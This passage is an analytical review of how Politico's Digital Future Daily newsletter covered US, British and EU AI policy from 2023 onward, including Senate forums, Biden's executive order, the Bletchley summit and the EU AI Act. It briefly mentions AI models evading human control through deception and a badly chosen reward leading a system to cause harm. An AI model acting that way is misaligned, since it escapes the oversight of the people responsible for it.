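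Senators' interest seems to have faded. Bloomberg Law's *HILL TECH BRIEF* (2023), which previewed the second forum on 24 October, predicted that the series would last into the new year. Schumer instead held the eighth and ninth forums on the same day, 6 December. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists two senators at the eighth, which covered "doomsday scenarios", and five at the ninth, which covered national security.

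Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", the probability that very advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and a "p(hope)". Stuart Russell, who had signed both of that spring's public appeals, rejected the question. He told Miller that the outcome was for people to decide, not something to forecast like the weather. He added that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. Omaar, whom Robertson had quoted in May, also attended and compared the danger to other hypothetical risks.

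The ninth forum was more lopsided. Miller counted two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests, most of whom came from the technology and defence industries. Over the first seven forums, 13 of 127 guests came from unions. Lazzaro (2023) nevertheless called the discussions productive in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, and Young told Axios that he had expected more disagreement about the government's role. Agreement was probably easier because the forums didn't have to produce the text of a bill.

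What Digital Future Daily wrote about the forums is unknown. They would have been harder to cover than the Altman hearing, because reporters had to rely on prepared statements and on what guests chose to repeat. The nearest traceable edition came out on 28 September, two weeks after the first forum, and was about an event Politico had organised itself. It opened with the question of what Washington would do about AI and quoted Young, but did not mention the forums or his part in hosting them.

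### Politico's own summit

Politico had held its AI & Tech Summit the day before, with members of Congress, company executives and officials as speakers. Robertson (2023), in *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC*, suggested that little had come of it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, said Congress was still deciding between a new agency and the existing sector regulators. Wheeler and Omaar had disagreed about that choice in the newsletter four months earlier.

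Young thought it "very likely" that the current Congress would pass some narrow AI rules, but Robertson found him vague on the details. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out that a looming government shutdown was an obstacle. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted stronger protections for children and had just asked Meta to delay its chatbots until someone had studied their effects on young users.

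China took up much of the edition. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked how stupid founders would feel if they had bet on relations with China staying the same or improving. In an audience poll, however, more people worried about existential risk than about global competition. A shorter item summarised an opinion piece by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who added a third camp, "Warriors", to the two Schreckinger had described. Warriors are hawks who see AI as a weapon against China, a label that would have fitted several of the summit's speakers.

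A publisher that hosts officials at its own event has an interest in pleasing them, because it will want them back, and in treating the event as news. The newsletter might not have led with a conference at which legislators offered few proposals if another company had run it. Still, Robertson made clear whose summit it was and wrote that legislators "didn't offer much reassurance". He also quoted his colleague Daniella Cheslow's observation that regulators were relying partly on the industry's goodwill. The summit also put politicians on the record, which Schumer's forums did not.

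The bigger weakness was that Robertson judged Congress by what its members had said on Politico's stage. In the week of the first forum, Blumenthal and Hawley had explained a framework for AI legislation at a hearing, and the Senate Commerce Committee had examined several consumer protection bills, according to the law firm Mintz (2023). Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons and Susan Collins had introduced a ban on deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political ads. Graham and Warren had a bill that Communications Daily called the first to envision licensing AI. The edition mentions none of these. A reader could have concluded that Congress had no proposals, rather than several that it had not passed.

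### The road map and what followed

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the Senate's committees to take over. Schumer's group published a road map of priorities for them in May 2024. In *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*, from the 13 June edition, Robertson (2024) called the road map "more of a plan to have a plan" than a piece of legislation.

The edition was mainly about an online poll of nearly 1,500 people by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which supports regulation and had given the results exclusively to the newsletter. More than half supported the road map and only 11 percent opposed it, but over a third were still unsure after hearing what it contained. Nearly three-quarters favoured privacy protections, while 45 percent supported federal money for AI research and 19 percent opposed it.

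Democrats were much keener than Republicans. Nearly three-quarters of them supported federal funding for safety tests, against 38 percent of Republicans, a gap far larger than the poll's five-point margin of error. The parties came closest on keeping dangerous AI away from foreign adversaries, which 84 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported.

Robertson identified the institute's position and took the "unsure" answers seriously, which is why the headline had an asterisk. But the survey questions, as he quoted them, listed attractive goals without mentioning a cost or a penalty. Few people will object to "creating privacy protections when AI is used" until they learn what companies or taxpayers must give up for them. The edition also covered the public's opinion of the road map in more detail than the road map itself. It mentioned a bill from Gary Peters and Thom Tillis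 on the government's own use of AI. Peters had held a hearing on that subject the day Altman testified, which Robertson called at the time the "wonkier" of the two hearings.

Altman next testified in Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that this time he stressed that regulation must not slow American AI down. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift in his stance, although he had given Welch the same warning two years before. Later that month the Take It Down Act became law. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It was the kind of narrow measure Young had predicted at Politico's summit, but the next Congress passed it.

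## How it covered the White House order, Bletchley Park and Europe

In July 2023, while Congress was still deliberating, the leading AI companies Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to police themselves. They announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for "safe and responsible" development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Four leading AI companies form self-governing regulatory agency* (2023). *US AI Regulatory Policy Update* (2023), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, records that the White House had also recently secured voluntary safety commitments from the industry.

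Digital Future Daily took up the subject within about a week. No copy of that edition has turned up. The only trace of it is Carnegie Council's *AI companies try to self-regulate* (2023), a 2 August notice from an ethics institute whose fellow Wendell Wallach the newsletter had quoted. It is not known what Wallach said or whether the newsletter thought self-regulation would work.

### What Biden's order required

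President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Much of it required federal departments to write guidance, plans and reports by set dates. Its main requirement for AI developers applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives examples of the danger, such as a model helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

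The Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers of such models to report to the government. Developers had to disclose what they were training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

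Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold for a model. The reporting rule didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model, so it was much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed to the Senate in May.

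The White House order also addressed present harms. It gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring, and it required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up an AI task force.

### The health provisions

The newsletter seems to have singled out the order's health provisions on the day of the signing. *ai vs health bureaucracy* (2023) survives on a blog without a byline or the name of any newsletter, but it refers to Politico's reporters by their first names, as Digital Future Daily did, and mentions that the order was published "today". The writer wondered how a "lumbering bureaucracy" would keep up with a technology that changes after it goes on sale.

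Most of the evidence came from Daniel Payne's reporting for Politico, which described AI products reaching hospitals with less testing than the government usually requires of new medical tools. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped draft the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that hospitals were using poorly tested products on patients. Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration expected to need continuing audits and certifications, because a single approval isn't enough for a product that keeps changing.

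The writer concluded that the order started a plan to create rules, "(Eventually. Maybe.)", rather than creating them. That was a fair reading of the health provisions, but the details were less accurate. The writer reported that the department had to produce a strategic plan "within the year". Under the official text, the department had 90 days to create the task force, which then had another 365 to write the plan, about fifteen months in all. The writer, who was quoting from a draft, also said the task force was responsible for the "development, maintenance, and use" of AI in healthcare. Under the signed order, the task force was to identify guidance in a list of areas that begins with those words, not to build medical software.

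Health was a sensible choice because it showed readers what the order might mean for a patient. But the item doesn't mention the reporting rule for the largest models. If another part of that day's edition explained the rule, that part is lost.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Two days after the signing, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It called problems such as bias and privacy "critically important" and said the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies in response,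 but they set no limit on what anyone could build.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments reached an agreement with AI companies on testing. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), governments would develop their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support independent tests of their next models. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of that spring's appeals, would lead an international report on the science. Britain also presented its new AI Safety Institute, which would test models and do research.

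### Sunak's fears and Harris's

In the 1 November edition, *A prism on the AI future*, Robertson (2023) called the Declaration's language "mostly boilerplate" and looked for the governments' real priorities in what their representatives said. He contrasted Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, with Kamala Harris, the American vice president. Sunak feared an "AI apocalypse" and wanted to rein in the most powerful models. Harris was more worried about current threats to society, and asked whether a flood of AI-made disinformation was not "existential for democracy".

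Governments were now taking sides in the spring's dispute between the two camps. Robertson's account improved on Schreckinger's from May by showing that politicians disagreed as well as researchers. He also gave a better reason why the disagreement mattered. Governments have limited political capital, so even one that takes both kinds of danger seriously must decide which to tackle first.

But Robertson drew the contrast between Harris and Sunak too sharply. Harris, in the words he quoted, spoke of "additional threats that also demand our action", which adds to Sunak's list of threats without rejecting any of them. The edition doesn't mention that her administration had just ordered developers to report on models that might help make biological weapons or escape human control. According to the UK government's summary, Sunak had said in a speech on 26 October that work on the most advanced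 models should go alongside action on immediate harms. Robertson also wrote that the Declaration "nods to" an extinction-level threat. The Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "extinction", and the governments that agreed to it hadn't necessarily accepted the stronger claim.

Robertson quoted Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, who voiced the industry's complaint that national efforts to regulate AI didn't "fit together". Clegg also wanted governments to agree on what a "frontier model" was, which was reasonable because they were preparing to test such models.

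The edition then covered an open letter shared with the newsletter by people outside "the public or private centers of power", who feared that badly designed rules would concentrate power and hurt competition. Robertson pointed out that one of them was Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI work. The letter appears to be Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose other well-placed signatories included Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, and Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of the French AI company Mistral. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League also signed it, so the letter had support from both the industry and its critics.

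### The second day, below the interview

The editions of 31 October and 2 November are missing. On Friday 3 November, *5 questions for Stanford's Fei-fei Li* (Robertson, 2023) led with an interview about the danger of listening to the wrong people. Li, a computer scientist who had served on a federal AI task force, thought government was too impressed by commercial products and the executives who sold them. She wanted it to invest in national laboratories and public research, partly because she thought people would trust a public evaluation of AI models more than a company's.

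Li named AI "sentience" as an overhyped technology. She said that "doomy rhetoric" about it drew attention away from immediate and potentially catastrophic risks. That is a good objection to arguments about sentience, but much of the worry about losing control doesn't depend on AI being sentient. In June, Louis Rosenberg had explained to the newsletter's readers how a badly chosen reward could lead a system to do harm, and his explanation didn't require the system to feel anything. The Friday format left no room for Robertson to raise this.

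The next item covered Sunak's "extremely chummy" public conversation with Elon Musk. Robertson then introduced the testing agreement with "Oh, and then there was the actual summit". He gave it three short paragraphs, although it was more specific than the Declaration, and didn't mention that it was voluntary. He listed every government and company involved, and China, which had signed the Declaration, was not among them. A few lines earlier he had quoted Musk saying that without China's participation "it's pointless", but he didn't connect that remark to China's absence from the agreement.

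Neither surviving summit edition mentions the AI Safety Institute. Participants left bolder ideas to later summits in South Korea and France, including the idea of presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

### Did the order aim at the right models?

A month after the signing, the newsletter finally devoted a full lead item to the reporting rule. *A security loophole in Biden’s AI executive order* (Robertson, 2023) carried a guest essay by two computer science professors who had written in with criticisms, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin. They argued that the order should have assessed models by how people used them instead of how developers made them.

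Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama gave the example of FraudGPT, a criminal service that wrote malicious code. Someone could build a more powerful version by further training a modest general-purpose model on harmful code, without coming near 10^26 operations. They preferred to strengthen the software that criminals attack. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program has no bugs, had always been too laborious for wide use, but AI might make it easy.

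They were right that a small model can do a lot of damage, but their remedy covers only part of it. Perfect software wouldn't stop the phishing emails that the newsletter had described in August, which work by fooling people. Nor would it help against a biological weapon, the danger for which the order had set its much lower threshold. The essay doesn't mention that threshold, and it claims that the rules for large models "do not respond to a specific harm", although the order's definition of those models lists several.

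They called the reporting requirements "modest" but also feared that the requirements would grow into licensing, which could shut out universities and small companies as computing became cheaper. They accused OpenAI and Anthropic of implying that only they could be trusted with the technology. Google, which also develops large models, sponsored the edition with messages about flood forecasting.

The newsletter returned to corporate power in January, when Robertson (2024), in *The looming AI monopolies*, interviewed two legal scholars who disagreed with part of this case. Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania wanted strong competition rules before a few companies could dominate AI. Sitaraman doubted that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would be enough, because their developers would still rent computing from a handful of cloud companies and rely on a few chipmakers.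 Both scholars praised the order for addressing competition, and Narechania was pleased that agencies were starting to ask whether their own purchases might entrench a monopolist.

In May 2024 the newsletter reduced the safety debate to two views, which it called "crude" and "equally Manichean". In one, rich developers scare regulators with exaggerated dangers so that the resulting rules will crush smaller competitors. In the other, reckless engineers cause a catastrophe because nobody restrains them. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's essay had made a more careful argument similar to the first view, and the reporting rule was a mild response to the concern behind the second.

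The edition offered the views of David McDonald, who had worked on early language software, as a way past these caricatures. He thought chatbots couldn't think or intend anything, and saw no danger in them. But the edition had already quoted the Declaration on harm that might be "deliberate or unintentional". When someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the person supplies the intention. The edition ended by suggesting that officials might have to look inside the machines for themselves. The order's demand for test results was at least a start on that.

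Robertson had asked in January what would happen to competition policy if Biden left the White House. Sitaraman took comfort from the number of Republicans who wanted to regulate big technology companies. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The deadline Biden's order had set for the health department's strategic plan was a week after the revocation.

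### Europe's AI Act

The European Union wanted binding law and had been working on its AI Act since 2021. In March 2024 the newsletter ran an excerpt from a long Politico investigation that showed how far the EU's position was from Washington's. At a G7 meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, the EU's Věra Jourová had promoted Europe's bans and heavy fines. Nathaniel Fick, the American digital envoy, proposed voluntary commitments and existing domestic laws instead. One Western diplomat said Washington "wasn't going to let Brussels get its way".

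Most of the sharpest remarks came from unnamed officials, who may have had reasons to make one side look stubborn. Still, the excerpt showed something the Bletchley coverage had missed, that Jourová and Fick were arguing over whether rules should bind companies at all. Governments disagree on that question even when they fear the same things.

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on Friday 8 December. The following Tuesday, in *What's actually happening with Europe's big AI law*, Robertson (2023) interviewed Gian Volpicelli, who had followed the legislation for Politico since 2021. Interviewing a colleague worked well because Volpicelli could explain the politics plainly and Robertson could ask what an American reader who had lost track would want to know.

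The original proposal regulated AI according to its use, with rules for risky settings such as schools, workplaces and critical infrastructure. ChatGPT, which came out after the first draft, could be used in all of them. Samuel Hammond had raised this problem in the newsletter in May. Volpicelli added that members of the European Parliament faced voters in June 2024 and could hardly tell them that the new AI law didn't apply to ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for the underlying models because they feared such rules would hurt innovation.

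The compromise created a category of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk". Volpicelli listed several proposed tests for it, including computing power, the number of business users and how many fields a model could be used in. He also reported that Spain, which was chairing the talks among national governments, considered 99 percent of the text more or less agreed, while officials in Paris were saying that the fight wasn't over. Wording was probably still missing on general-purpose AI, law enforcement and the list of banned practices. He expected American companies to be more cautious about releasing their newest products in Europe, and noted that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wasn't yet available there.

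The interview did not explain how the negotiators had settled the dispute over facial recognition, the most important question for readers worried about police surveillance. Volpicelli named it as one of the two main disputes, since Parliament wanted a complete ban and national governments wanted the police to keep using the technology. Robertson asked how the negotiators had settled the argument over models, but his other questions were about Mistral, American companies and the unfinished text.

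The newsletter covered the final text of the EU's AI Act on 18 January, in a short item below the interview on monopolies. The text allowed significant exceptions to the facial recognition ban, and Robertson quoted the German legislator Svenja Hahn, who called them "an attack on civil rights". The same item reported that the restrictions on general-purpose AI would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. This figure is the total number of operations used to train a model, but Robertson mistakenly described it as operations per second. A computer that fast would be a hundred thousand times faster than the clusters Biden wanted reported.

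The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which had been due that August. Those rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*.
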